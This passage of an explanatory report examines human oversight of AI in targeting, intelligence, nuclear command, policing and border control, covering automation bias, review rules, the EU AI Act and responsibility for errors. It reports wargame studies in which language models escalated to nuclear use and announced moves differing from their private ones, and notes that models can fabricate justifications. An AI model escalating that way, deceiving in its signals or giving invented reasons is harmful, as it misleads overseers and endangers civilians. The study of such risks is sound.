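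The organisation also has to check the scores against results. If software labels 200 objects with "90% certain", about 180 of the labels should be correct. After a move to a new region, only 140 might be correct, while the screen still shows 90%. The analyst can't discover this from the screen, so her organisation has to test the scores again and correct or remove them.

An explanation informs an operator if it gives her something to check that might prove the AI's answer wrong. For example, software could outline the object it has labelled a launch tube, and she might see that it is a rolled-up tarpaulin. A sentence saying that the object's features are "consistent with a launcher" gives her nothing to check, but may still persuade her.

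In trials, explaining an AI's suggestions has not reliably protected people from its errors. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), wrong suggestions about tutoring misled people whether the AI gave a bare label, written reasoning or highlighted text. When the AI gave a wrong bare label, tutors were wrong in 66% of cases, compared with 76% for people recruited online. When it added written reasoning, there was no detectable difference between the two groups. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* describes a randomised study in which a biased model made clinicians less accurate and explanations did not fully restore their accuracy.

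Questions seem more promising. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), people whom the AI prompted with questions became more likely to follow its correct suggestions and less likely to follow its wrong ones. Giving people detailed reasoning or asking them to reflect on their own confidence made little difference. A targeting program could display the question "What else on a building site has this shape?" This would at least direct the analyst back to the image, though we can't tell from these experiments how well it would work with a tired crew.

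### Overrides, defaults and logs

Aircraft makers have long disagreed about when a person should be able to overrule a machine. Airbus sets hard limits, so a pilot cannot make a manoeuvre that would break the aircraft or put it out of control. Boeing sets soft limits, so the aircraft warns the pilot but lets them go ahead. Kahn and colleagues note that both companies have good safety records, and conclude that either approach can work if the maker applies it consistently and explains it to crews.

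A targeting interface can let an analyst do more than approve or reject the people the software proposes. She might exclude a district from the search, raise the score a person needs to be proposed, or ask for other courses of action. These controls let her correct how the software selects people, so she does not have to keep rejecting the same mistake.

The default when an analyst does not respond also matters. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* cites a finding that automation bias is especially strong under time pressure and where an interface encourages people to accept by default. If a proposal goes through after 30 seconds unless the analyst objects, her absence counts as approval. A planned strike should not go ahead unless someone approves it. A ship's crew facing a salvo of missiles may reasonably want their defences to fire unless they object.

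Logs help investigators reconstruct a decision afterwards. A useful log records the software's version, the data it used, what the screen displayed, the analyst's first answer and her final decision. An investigator can then tell whether she ignored a warning or never received one. The AutoPractices Project's *Strengthening Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2026), a toolkit from the University of Southern Denmark, proposes something like an airliner's "black box" that would also record events from the point of view of the people involved. The toolkit warns that documentation does not reduce risk unless an organisation acts on it.

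### Supervising language models and agents

A conventional recognition program that mistakes a lorry for a launcher produces only a wrong label, but a language model can make the same mistake and support it with paragraphs of confident prose. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* describes a study of clinicians who worked through difficult eye cases with and without conversational AI. With the AI, they felt more confident and found the work easier, even when they had dropped a correct answer for a wrong one. Their confidence rose without justification in about a third of cases. A randomised trial described in *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* also found that physicians relied too much on a language model when it was wrong.

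None of the studies identified in *Augmentation or erosion?* had directly tested whether fluent writing leads people to trust a model, though the paper calls this a plausible concern. People might instead have trusted the model because it was usually right.

CSET warns that language models can fabricate justifications. A model generates an explanation the same way it generates any other text, so the explanation may not describe how it reached its answer. Suppose a model ranks a man as a likely fighter, and the stated reason is that he often changes phones. An analyst can delete the phone changes from a copy of the man's file and run the model again. If the ranking stays the same, the phone changes were not necessary to the result, although they may have contributed. This test takes longer than reading the explanation but provides better evidence of how the model reached its ranking.

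Supervision is even harder with AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps with little human direction, for instance by searching databases, comparing records and writing up the result. If each step has an independent 1% chance of a mistake, a 20-step task has an 18% chance of containing at least one, and a 50-step task has a 39% chance.

An early mistake can also make the later work look better than it is. For example, an agent compiling a file on a suspected militant might confuse him early on with another man of the same name, then gather that man's address, calls and travel. The file would look reliable to the officer who reads it, because these details all describe the other man and so agree with one another.

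She would have had a much better chance of catching this if the agent had stopped after matching the name. But if it asked for permission at all 20 steps, 30 tasks would produce 600 requests, and she would probably start approving them without reading them. Designers therefore have to choose a few stopping points, such as after the agent settles on an identity and before it does anything irreversible.

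There is little evidence yet about where to put them. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) examines ways to make people think about an AI's plan, but for writing tasks. The AutoPractices toolkit covers currently available AI, and its compilers expect that some of its advice will need to change for agents.

### When does a second reviewer help?

As an alternative to AI advice, Berger and colleagues propose that a person and an AI judge each case separately. If they agree, that answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person who has seen neither answer breaks the tie. Using people's existing unaided answers, the researchers calculated that this method would be 4.45 percentage points more accurate than giving people AI advice. It needed a tiebreaker in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the task.

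However, the method did 11.9 points worse than AI advice in cases where the AI was wrong. The reason is clear from the formula for its accuracy, where *h* is the chance that each person is right and *a* is the chance that the AI is right:

*ha* + *h*²(1 − *a*) + (1 − *h*)*ah*

The middle term covers the AI's mistakes. To correct one, both people have to be right, which happens less often than one person being right. The method is more accurate overall because the AI was right 77% of the time, and tiebreakers backed its correct answers far more often than people advised by the AI adopted them.

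An army may care more about one kind of mistake than about overall accuracy. Suppose software proposes 1,000 names, 50 of them civilians, and each reviewer independently judges 90% of the names correctly.

| Rule | Civilians left on the list | Fighters wrongly removed |
|---|---|---|
| No review | 50 | 0 |
| One reviewer decides | 5 | 95 |
| A second reviewer breaks ties | About 10 | About 10 |
| Both reviewers must approve | Fewer than 1 | About 180 |

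The tiebreaker rule produces the fewest mistakes overall but leaves twice as many civilians on the list as a single reviewer does. An army that wants to protect civilians should require both reviewers to approve, and accept that it will miss more fighters.

These figures all depend on the reviewers making different mistakes. If both look at the same badly cropped image with the software's label already on it, they may well be wrong about the same people. In the extreme case, the second reviewer approves every civilian the first one missed, and five stay on the list under the last rule, the same number as with one reviewer. Skitka's students who worked in pairs with a shared aid did no better than those who worked alone, which gives some support to this worry. A second reviewer should start from the original evidence, without seeing the software's answer or her colleague's. Ideally, she should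 also have a source that neither the software nor her colleague used.

### Standing orders, refusal and groupthink

A standing procedure can settle in advance how far a unit trusts its software. CSET recommends that commanders specify the time, place and circumstances in which people may use a decision-support system. An order might forbid strikes based only on the software's identification when there is snow on the ground, or suspend use of the software after an update until somebody has tested it. An analyst then doesn't have to argue the point during an operation. But a bad procedure repeats one mistake in every unit that follows it, as happened when the US Army made automatic engagement the default for Patriot, so every such order needs a review date.

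People also need to be able to refuse. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) describes how even the most junior sailor on an aircraft carrier's flight deck could halt operations on seeing a danger, without asking a superior first. Officers might later question the sailor's judgement, but they would not punish an honest mistake.

A targeting cell could adopt the same rule. An analyst's objection would stop a proposal until someone outside her chain of command had looked at it, and her superiors could not hold the number of her objections against her. She should also have to give a reason when she approves a name, so that refusing does not take more paperwork than approving. CSET suggests appointing a "responsible AI officer" in each unit to report AI incidents to a higher authority. The analyst could take a complaint to this officer if her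 own commander had dismissed it.

Researchers call organisations "high-reliability" if they do dangerous work with few accidents. Kahn and colleagues note that the idea began with studies of aircraft carriers and that healthcare researchers have since taken it up. Carriers are an imperfect model for targeting because their crews can see hazards such as a loose cable and soon learn whether an aircraft landed safely, while a targeting cell may never learn that it chose the wrong man. The early researchers also picked organisations with good records, so they could not show that less successful ones lacked the same practices.

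Groupthink, in which people's wish to agree stops them from raising doubts, can make even a well-designed right of refusal ineffective. Language models may make groupthink worse. If five planners ask the same assistant about an enemy's intentions, they may arrive at a meeting with the same answer and mistake it for five independent opinions. Planners could write down their own views before consulting the assistant, and the most junior could speak first at the meeting.

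A commander can also appoint a "red team" to argue against the plan. After an official inquiry criticised how Britain had gone to war in Iraq, the British defence ministry published a handbook in 2018 that recommended red teams and told staff that anybody could challenge a decision. A red team that relies on the same AI summary as the planners will probably miss the same things, so red teams need access to the original intelligence.

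### How well tested is the AutoPractices advice?

The AutoPractices toolkit contains 54 sets of practices drawn from surveys, interviews and workshops with 49 specialists. It groups the advice into four recommendations: set boundaries early, keep users and developers talking to each other, make education a priority, and have each organisation plan how to put the rest into effect. It also notes that senior leaders may have less control than they think, because people who designed or bought the system have already narrowed their choices.

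The toolkit reports these specialists' recommendations but does not test whether they work. Trials by other researchers are relevant to some of the recommendations, but the participants were mostly students, clinicians and members of the public.

| Recommended practice | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Teach people about automation bias | Partly tested: an explanation helped Skitka's students follow fewer wrong instructions |
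| Have several operators review a target | Partly tested: Berger and colleagues found gains from separate judgements, but Skitka's pairs did no better |
| Show the data that led to a target | Related explanations have mixed results |
| Let people override or slow the system | Mainly expert judgement and lessons from accidents |
| Set limits on use before development starts | Expert judgement |
| Log the targeting process | Expert judgement, with aviation as a model |
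| Encourage honest feedback | Expert judgement, with some support from studies of carriers |

Expert judgement is sometimes enough to justify a measure without a randomised trial. Logs, for example, clearly help investigators learn more. The case for trials is stronger with a measure such as displaying explanations, which sounds helpful but can make people trust wrong answers more.

### Does every check cost too much time?

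Checks are slow, and an enemy who skips them may shoot first. In the earlier example of 120 recommendations an hour at ten minutes each, an army needed 20 reviewers working without a break. If a third of the cases go to a tiebreaker, it needs about 27, and those cases take at least ten minutes longer. A missile crew with 15 seconds to act cannot use that method.

But many of the measures take no time during an engagement. A commander can set the limits on a system's use weeks beforehand, and a clearer screen saves time. Slower checks can be reserved for the decisions where they matter most. The AutoPractices Project recommends more human intervention as the risk rises, including "tactical patience", or deliberately slowing the pace. A commander usually has time for this when the target is a building, and sometimes when it is a person under surveillance.

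Mistakes also cause delays. In Hawley's view, the restrictions that followed the two Patriot shootdowns of 2003 effectively took the system out of the war.

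## How does oversight differ in intelligence, nuclear command, policing and border control?

Oversight of AI away from the battlefield differs in how much time the supervisor has, whether the supervisor ever finds out if the output was right, and whether the affected person can contest it. A detective can take a week to check a suspect's alibi, but a president who receives a missile warning may have only minutes to respond. Letting people contest an output improves accuracy as well as fairness, because a man whom software has wrongly identified may be the only person who knows where he was that day.

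| Setting | Time to decide | Can anyone check the output against the truth? | Can the affected person contest it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | Days or months, less in a crisis | Often only years later, or never | Rarely, because the work is secret |
| Nuclear command | Minutes after a missile warning, years for planning | A false alarm, soon afterwards; a war plan, almost never | No |
| Policing | Usually days before an arrest, seconds after a live camera alert | Often, through alibis and other evidence | Yes, if they learn that police used the software |
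| Border control | Seconds at a passport gate, weeks for a visa | An identity, usually; a prediction about someone refused entry, hardly ever | Sometimes, but often from abroad or without knowing the reason |

### How AI shapes what leaders see

Leaders cannot sit in on a foreign government's meetings, so they rely on an intelligence service to observe and interpret for them. Martin, in *ai and expertise*, calls this a delegation of their senses and sense-making. A service that uses AI delegates part of that work to the AI.

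The CIA plans to put AI "coworkers" into its analysts' software. Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026) reports that the agency's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said the AI would help draft key judgments but would not do analysts' thinking for them. That distinction is hard to maintain, because the key judgments are the conclusions that busy leaders read. Ellis also said the agency had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) adds that no human took part in writing it.

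Suppose an intelligence service intercepts 10,000 messages about troops near a border. One program translates them, another picks the 200 most relevant, and a third condenses those into two pages. An analyst uses the two pages to write a paragraph warning the president that the neighbouring army is preparing to attack. The warning may be based on one officer's guess, and a message giving the date when the troops go home may be among the 9,800 that nobody read.

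An analyst can catch misstatements in the software's summary by reading the message behind each important sentence. To catch omissions, she has to look at the messages the software discarded. If 1% of those messages matter, a random sample of 100 has about a 63% chance of including at least one of them.

People who oversee AI in intelligence work seldom learn whether a forecast was sound. Suppose software predicts an invasion and the president sends troops to the border. If no attack follows, that could mean the forecast was wrong or that the troops deterred the attack. The United States discovered how wrong its estimates of Iraq's weapons had been only after it invaded in 2003.

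Even a long record may not help much. Suppose a program gives a 10% chance of war in each of 20 crises when the true chance is 20%. There is about a one-in-five chance that two or fewer wars will follow, which would make the program look accurate. Twenty serious crises could take a decade, by which time the service would have replaced the program several times. The service can test forecasts on questions with quick answers, such as whether a minister will resign this month, but a program that does well on those may still be bad at predicting wars.

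DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI* that CIA director John Ratcliffe has said the agency can't wait for a risk-free approach. He is right that no such approach exists, but an agency can correct its course only if it finds out about its mistakes, which is harder in intelligence than in most work.

### What do language models recommend in a crisis?

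Researchers have used wargames to study what language models advise about using force. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues found that most models escalated simulated conflicts suddenly and unpredictably. The same year, Lamparth and colleagues found that models could be more aggressive than national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

The concern remains with newer models. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play rival leaders in 21 simulated nuclear crises. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an action and privately chose its actual one, which could be different. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. A model deliberately chose all-out nuclear war only once. No model chose any of the eight available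 concessions, even when losing.

Deadlines seemed to make a large difference to nuclear use. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. There were few games of each kind, and Payne notes that the deadlines came with different scenarios, so other differences between the scenarios may have contributed.

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) got much more cautious answers in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*. They asked eight models to advise real nuclear-armed states in 76 crises, choosing between no escalation, a conventional threat or attack, and a nuclear threat or attack. Every model chose nuclear use in fewer than 2% of its answers, but nuclear threats in 8% to 22%.

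The studies' different methods may explain much of the gap. Payne's models competed against an opponent over many turns, while Jensen's answered a single question. Neither study tested human experts on the same scenarios, so we can't tell whether people would have been more restrained.

The most useful finding for someone supervising a model is that its advice often changed when it was asked the same question again. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, shuffling the options each time. All five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation prompts, and for 24% a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asks once would not see this variation. If a model recommends a nuclear threat a fifth of the time, a single query has an 80% chance of missing it, and five queries still have a 33% chance.

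Models also chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use more often when advising North Korea (31% of answers) than when advising the United States (10%). The researchers caution that this difference isn't necessarily bias, since countries have different nuclear doctrines.

The language a model reasons in may also affect its advice. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) describes a game between a fictional country with nuclear weapons and a rival without them, in which only the language varied. According to Jensen and colleagues' summary, some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. Allied staff working in different languages could therefore get different advice from the same model.

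Before passing on a model's answer, an analyst can repeat the question, reword it and swap the countries. If the recommendation changes, she should tell the decision-maker. A consistent answer may still be a bad one. Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation and also chose nuclear use most often.

### What have nuclear-armed states promised?

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have in some form promised or supported human control over nuclear use. Israel and North Korea have not. Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* collects their statements, whose wording varies:

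| State | Statement |
|---|---|
| United States | A human "in the loop" for "informing and executing" the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use (2026) |
| United Kingdom | "Human political control" of its nuclear weapons at all times (2022) |
| France | Human control and involvement in all actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use (2022, jointly with Britain and the United States) |
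| Russia | Human involvement and judgment play "a decisive role" (2026) |
| China | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons (2024, jointly with the United States) |
| India | Nuclear decisions "will remain under human control" (2026) |
| Pakistan | Supports "meaningful human control" over nuclear use and urges other nuclear states to endorse it |

The word "informing" makes the American and French statements broader than the Chinese one. It suggests that people must stay involved in early warning, when sensors are used to detect an attack, and perhaps in planning the responses a president can choose from. But an officer who reads an AI-generated alert and passes it on arguably meets this requirement. The states have not agreed on definitions or limits for AI in these tasks, and they are not discussing how to enforce the principle.

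A president can keep a promise to make the final decision on nuclear use even after software has identified the attack, estimated its size and ranked the possible responses. *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Kimball, 2026), by the director of the Arms Control Association, warns of automation bias among leaders under stress.

False alarms are the main danger because real attacks are so rare. Suppose a warning system raises a false alarm on one day in 10,000, or about once in 27 years, and detects 99% of real attacks. If the chance of an attack on an ordinary day is one in a million, an alarm has only about a 1% chance of being real. In a severe crisis, when the chance of an attack might be one in 1,000, the same alarm has about a 91% chance of being real, though about one in eleven would still be false. The officer on duty therefore has to consider the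 political situation as well as the warning on the screen.

An officer assessing a missile warning needs evidence from a separate source. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles, and because ground radar had not confirmed the launch. If one AI program had merged the satellite and radar data into a single assessment, he might not have been able to see that they disagreed. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation warns that AI systems could produce false conclusions that appear accurate.

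AI could also make early warning safer. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons*, it could process satellite and radar data faster, giving leaders more time. New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* argues that a decision-support tool could help a president compare the damage from different responses, which is hard to do in a few minutes with little help. This is reasonable, since a rushed human decision is a low standard to beat. But the tool would need to give much steadier advice than the models Jensen and colleagues tested.

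Some writers think the danger is exaggerated. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* says militaries are rapidly adopting AI "but not for nuclear decision-making", and that authoritarian leaders are especially unwilling to give up control. In March 2026, however, the commander of American nuclear forces told Congress that AI was "now integral" to his command's mission, where it helps interpret large amounts of data. Both statements can be true because the commander was describing the analysis that comes before a decision, which is where the pledges are vaguest.

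### Can states make the pledges operational?

In November, the Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) called for cooperative security agreements that would turn the broad principle of human control into operational safeguards. Kimball had proposed several such measures in July, including "firebreaks" in command systems that would block any step towards nuclear use that a person had not approved. He also wants early-warning AI to have no physical connection to launch systems, and he opposes using AI to select targets for nuclear war plans.

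He also wants nuclear states to report their use of AI regularly to an international group of experts. In September, *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (Kimball, 2026) added a call for independent audits.

A physical gap between software and launch controls would stop the software from launching a missile, but it would not help a president who believed a false alarm. A ban on AI in war planning would address the stage before a launch decision, but other countries could hardly verify it. The Federation of American Scientists notes that states may have no way to check whether other states keep humans in control. Reports and audits would help only as far as governments let outsiders see highly secret systems.

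Kimball's proposal to move away from prompt retaliation would probably help the human overseer most, because it would give her more time. Supporters of prompt retaliation object that a country that waits may lose its missiles on the ground. Submarines reduce that risk because an enemy would struggle to destroy them all in a first strike, but not every nuclear state has a reliable submarine force.

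### How did police arrest the wrong people?

Police usually have more time and more ways to check an AI output than a nuclear commander does. Even so, officers have arrested innocent people after facial-recognition matches they could have disproved.

In 2018 a man stole watches from a shop in Detroit. Police ran a still from the security video through facial-recognition software, which returned an old driving-licence photograph of Robert Williams. *Wrongfully Accused by an Algorithm* (The New York Times, 2020) reported that the document with the match stated it was only a lead and not sufficient grounds for an arrest. Detectives then showed his photograph in a line-up to a security contractor, who picked him. She had not seen the theft and had only watched the same video. Police arrested Williams in front of his family in January 2020 and held him for about 30 hours.

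The line-up was not an independent check, because facial-recognition software searches for people who resemble the thief, and a witness may well pick the same lookalike. If software wrongly matches one face in 100,000 and police search a million photographs, they should expect about ten false matches. If the thief is not in the database, every match is an innocent person. An alibi, a fingerprint or a phone record would be a much better check, because the software did not use it to choose the suspect.

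In 2023, Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff for a carjacking after a similar facial-recognition match and line-up. She was eight months pregnant, but the woman in the video did not look pregnant. A 2024 settlement with Williams bars the city's police from arresting someone based only on a facial-recognition match, or on a line-up held directly after a match without independent evidence.

The problem extended beyond Detroit. In January 2025 The Washington Post reported that 15 American police departments had arrested people after software matched them, with no other evidence connecting them to the crime. Mail.ru's *Politico*, a Russian summary of American news, mentions a 50-year-old woman who spent four months in jail because of a facial-identification error.

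We can't tell from these cases how often review fails. Nobody has counted the false matches that detectives correctly rejected, and some innocent people may have pleaded guilty without learning that software had identified them. But the known victims could at least contest the accusation with an alibi or in court, which a person on a secret watch list usually cannot do.

### Why are border tools harder to check?

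A passport gate compares a traveller's face with one photograph. If it rejects him, an officer can usually settle the matter in minutes. A program's prediction of whether he will overstay a visa is much harder to check, because if an official refuses the visa, nobody can find out whether he would have gone home on time.

Searches also give one-sided feedback. Officers learn which flagged passengers had no contraband, but they would have to search some unflagged passengers at random to estimate how many smugglers the software misses.

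Human review can still prevent a lot of harm. In a 2022 ruling on airline passenger data, the European Union's Court of Justice cited figures from 2018 and 2019 showing that individual review had cleared at least five out of six people flagged by automated processing. Officers who know that most flags are wrong have good reason to check each one. The figures do not show how many real suspects the reviewers also cleared.

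Other border agencies make it harder for officials to reject a tool's advice. In 2024 The Guardian reported on a British Home Office tool that recommends immigration cases for action. Officials had to write an explanation when they rejected a recommendation, but not when they accepted one.

### What does the EU AI Act require?

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 has the most detailed legal rules on human oversight for police and border tools. Article 14 requires the makers of "high-risk" systems, which include many used in policing, migration and biometric identification, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. A separate article requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight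 to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

The Act adds a second check for remote biometric identification, such as searching a database for a face from a security camera. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent, trained and authorised people have separately verified it. The rule does not cover passport gates that only confirm a traveller's claimed identity.

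The two-person check does not apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum if it is considered disproportionate under EU or national law. Governments can therefore remove it where a mistake can get someone detained. The check also adds little if both officers rely on the same blurred image, much as the detectives and the contractor relied on the same video in the Williams case.

The Act exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a public agency or a private company operates them. Intelligence agencies can therefore avoid Article 14 when their purpose is national security, although the people they watch have the least chance of spotting a mistake. If police use a military system for ordinary law enforcement, the Act applies to that use.

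The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as policing and border control, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, as the National Law Review explained in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

### Can oversight rules make bad tools look acceptable?

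Ben Green, an American researcher on government algorithms, thinks rules like these can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and argued that they rely on people to catch an algorithm's mistakes, which people mostly cannot do reliably, and that the policies therefore make flawed tools seem safe. An agency can buy a program it would otherwise have struggled to defend by promising that an officer will review every result. If something goes wrong, the agency and the supplier can blame the officer.

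Green wants agencies to show that an algorithm is appropriate for a decision at all, and to provide evidence that people can oversee it in the way proposed, before they use it. The public or its representatives would then have to approve it. Under this test, Detroit's police would have had to show how often detectives catch false matches before relying on detectives to catch them.

One reply to Green is that oversight sometimes works. Officers cleared most of the flagged air passengers, and some kinds of training have reduced errors in experiments. Green can accept this, because he asks for evidence and does not assume that every form of review fails. His argument is weaker against Article 14 than against a rule that only requires human sign-off, because Article 14 mentions automation bias and requires a system that people can understand and stop. But it does not require anyone to measure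 how many errors the human overseers catch.

In *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the legal scholar Johann Laux proposes that institutions treat human overseers as fallible too, and supervise them through measures such as collective decisions, limited terms and outside review. This would keep the human check without relying on one conscientious person, but it would cost more.

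An agency should also compare an AI tool with existing practice. Witnesses pick the wrong person from line-ups, and visa officers have prejudices, so a flawed program with imperfect review could be better than either. If the agency has not made this comparison, its promise of human review gives the public little reason to accept the program.

Green's criticism also applies to nuclear command and intelligence, although his remedy fits them less well. A pledge to keep a human in the loop could make governments more comfortable about using AI in early warning, even if nobody has tested whether an officer could recognise the system's false alarms. But governments cannot publish the details of a missile-warning system for public approval. Legislators or inspectors with security clearance could instead examine the test results in private, provided that the agency has tested its officers as well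 as its software.

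## Who answers for a decision made with AI?

Even careful inspectors will miss some of a system's faults. When one of those faults contributes to a civilian's death, somebody should explain what happened, the family should receive compensation, and anyone who behaved badly enough should face punishment. These duties can fall on different people, and arguments about who is "responsible" are often confused because the two sides mean different duties.

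### The responsibility gap

A responsibility gap is a harmful outcome for which no person can fairly answer, because nobody could foresee or control what the system did. The philosopher Andreas Matthias described the problem in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), and Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). Put together, their reasoning is roughly this:

1. It is fair to hold someone responsible for an outcome only if they could have foreseen it and had some control over it.
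2. A machine that learns can behave in ways that neither its makers nor its users could foresee or control.
3. The machine cannot bear the responsibility itself, because nobody can meaningfully punish it.
4. Some of the harm these machines cause is therefore nobody's responsibility.
5. An army may kill in war only if somebody can fairly answer for the deaths.
6. Armies should therefore not use weapons of this kind.

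The last two steps are Sparrow's. Matthias left societies to choose between giving up such machines and living with the gap.

One reply is that commanders answer for the choice to deploy an AI program. They can foresee that some of its outputs will be wrong, even if they can't tell which. If tests show that 5% of the outputs are mistaken, an officer who acts on them without further checks has accepted those mistakes. A driver who takes a car with bad brakes onto the road is in much the same position, although he can't predict whom he will hit.

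Sparrow accepted this reply for ordinary weapons that sometimes miss, but thought it became unfair as machines chose more for themselves. But if a weapon's choices are that unpredictable, using it looks reckless, and the commander is to blame after all. The harder case is software that did well in honest tests and then failed in a way nobody had seen before. Perhaps nobody deserves blame for the resulting deaths. But the same is true when a well-made shell has a faulty fuse, and few people conclude that armies must give up shells. Step 5 therefore seems too strict if "answer for" means "take the blame", and more convincing if it means that somebody must explain the deaths and compensate the families.

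Another reply is that people can share responsibility. Marcus Schulzke argued in *Autonomous Weapons and Distributed Responsibility* (2013) that developers, commanders and civilian leaders are each partly responsible, because they all set limits on what the weapon can do. This is plausible as philosophy, but in practice each can blame the others unless somebody has written down their duties beforehand.

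Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci think the argument treats several problems as one. In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), they distinguish four gaps. The remedies in the table are examples.

| Gap | What is missing | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Somebody who deserves blame or punishment | Clear duties to test and check, with penalties for neglect |
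| Moral accountability | People who can understand and explain their own part in what happened | Tools and training that let users give real reasons for a decision |
| Public accountability | An official explanation that citizens can examine | Logs and published investigations |
| Active responsibility | People who know their duties in advance and want to fulfil them | Training for engineers as well as officers |

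Punishing an analyst might close the culpability gap without explaining to the public why her software proposed the target. A full public report can be worth having even if no one is prosecuted.

### The moral crumple zone

With decision-support software, there is always somebody to blame, because a person approved the output. The American anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish thinks this person often gets too much of the blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she argues that the nearest human operator can absorb the blame for an automated system's failure and so protect the system and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

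One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Operators thought a valve had closed because of a light on their panel, but the light showed only that the equipment had sent the command to close it. The valve was stuck open. The US Army board that recommended a reprimand for the Patriot tactical director in 2003 gave similar weight to the last person in the chain.

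The operator can also be at fault. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors decided against charging the company, and the safety driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Federal investigators found that she had been looking at her phone. They also found that Uber had turned off the car maker's emergency braking while Uber's software was driving, and that the company supervised its safety drivers poorly. The driver deserved some blame, but she was the only one to face a criminal charge.

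AI can also protect the person who makes the decision. In his article for the Modern War Institute, Hay writes that a commander who trusts his own judgement and gets it wrong may look reckless, but if he follows an AI recommendation, he can argue that he used the most advanced tool available. Both effects could occur after the same strike. The commander could blame the recommendation and the supplier could reply that a human approved it, leaving the analyst who clicked "approve" with nobody else to blame.

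### What must an army do before it attacks?

The main treaty rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. Article 57 requires attackers to take constant care to spare civilians and to do everything feasible to verify that a target is lawful. The United States, Israel and Iran never joined the treaty, but Boothby (2026), in *The 28 February 2026 Minab School Attack*, considers its relevant rules binding on them.

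What is feasible depends on a person's rank. An analyst can't order new satellite pictures of every building on a list, but a senior commander can do so months before a war. Kumar (2026) therefore notes in *Was the Attack on an Iranian Primary School a War Crime?* that the duty to gather information can extend to the top of the chain of command.

States also disagree about how good the information must be. Kumar writes that Australia, France and the Netherlands, among others, read the rules as requiring accurate intelligence about an area before an attack. Under the Pentagon's *Law of War Manual*, people should judge targets in good faith on the information available to them at the time. By that standard, an officer who relies on an old file may have acted lawfully if nobody gave her a newer one, so it is important to ask separately whether her army did enough to keep its files current.

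Article 36 of the same treaty requires its members to review whether a new weapon, or a new means or method of warfare, would be unlawful. The United States reviews weapons under its own policy. It is unclear whether a program that only recommends targets needs such a review, and Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, want the Pentagon to review these programs routinely. A review could record that a program doesn't check the age of its data, though it can't reveal that a particular file is out of date. Officials who had read that record could not later claim they didn't know about the missing check.

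### When is a mistake a crime?

Rona (2026) explains in *The Iranian School Strike* that a violation of the law of war is not always a war crime. A state can fail in its duty to verify a target even if none of its soldiers has committed a crime, because a criminal conviction also requires a guilty state of mind.

Suppose an analyst approves a strike on a building that turns out to be a school. If she made every check she could and had no reason for doubt, she made an honest and reasonable mistake, which is not a crime. If she could have checked the date of her photograph of the building but forgot, she was negligent. In that case, her state may have broken its duty to take precautions, but on the usual view she has not committed a war crime.

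Now suppose she noticed that the photograph was nine years old, realised that the building might have changed, and approved the strike anyway. That is recklessness, and legal systems differ on whether it is enough for a war crime. The tribunal that tried crimes from the wars in the former Yugoslavia ruled in 2003 that it is, because someone who recklessly attacks civilians acts "wilfully". Kumar writes that in American military law "willfully" generally means on purpose, so recklessness would not be enough. If the analyst knew that the building was a working school with no military use, she is guilty under either definition.

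Someone who relies on an AI tool carelessly but honestly may not be committing a crime, because criminal law mostly punishes people for risks they knew they were taking. Automation bias makes a conviction less likely, since an analyst who trusts the tool completely does not notice the risk and so cannot have decided to accept it.

Lawyers disagree about how much a court may infer from a serious failure. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* reasonably treats gross failures to verify a target as possible evidence of recklessness or intent. It then argues that the failures at Minab were so obvious that it would be hard to deny that the people who chose the target either meant to attack unlawfully or accepted the risk. That conclusion is premature, because an officer who saw only a summary may not have known about a wall that is obvious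 to an investigator with a satellite archive.

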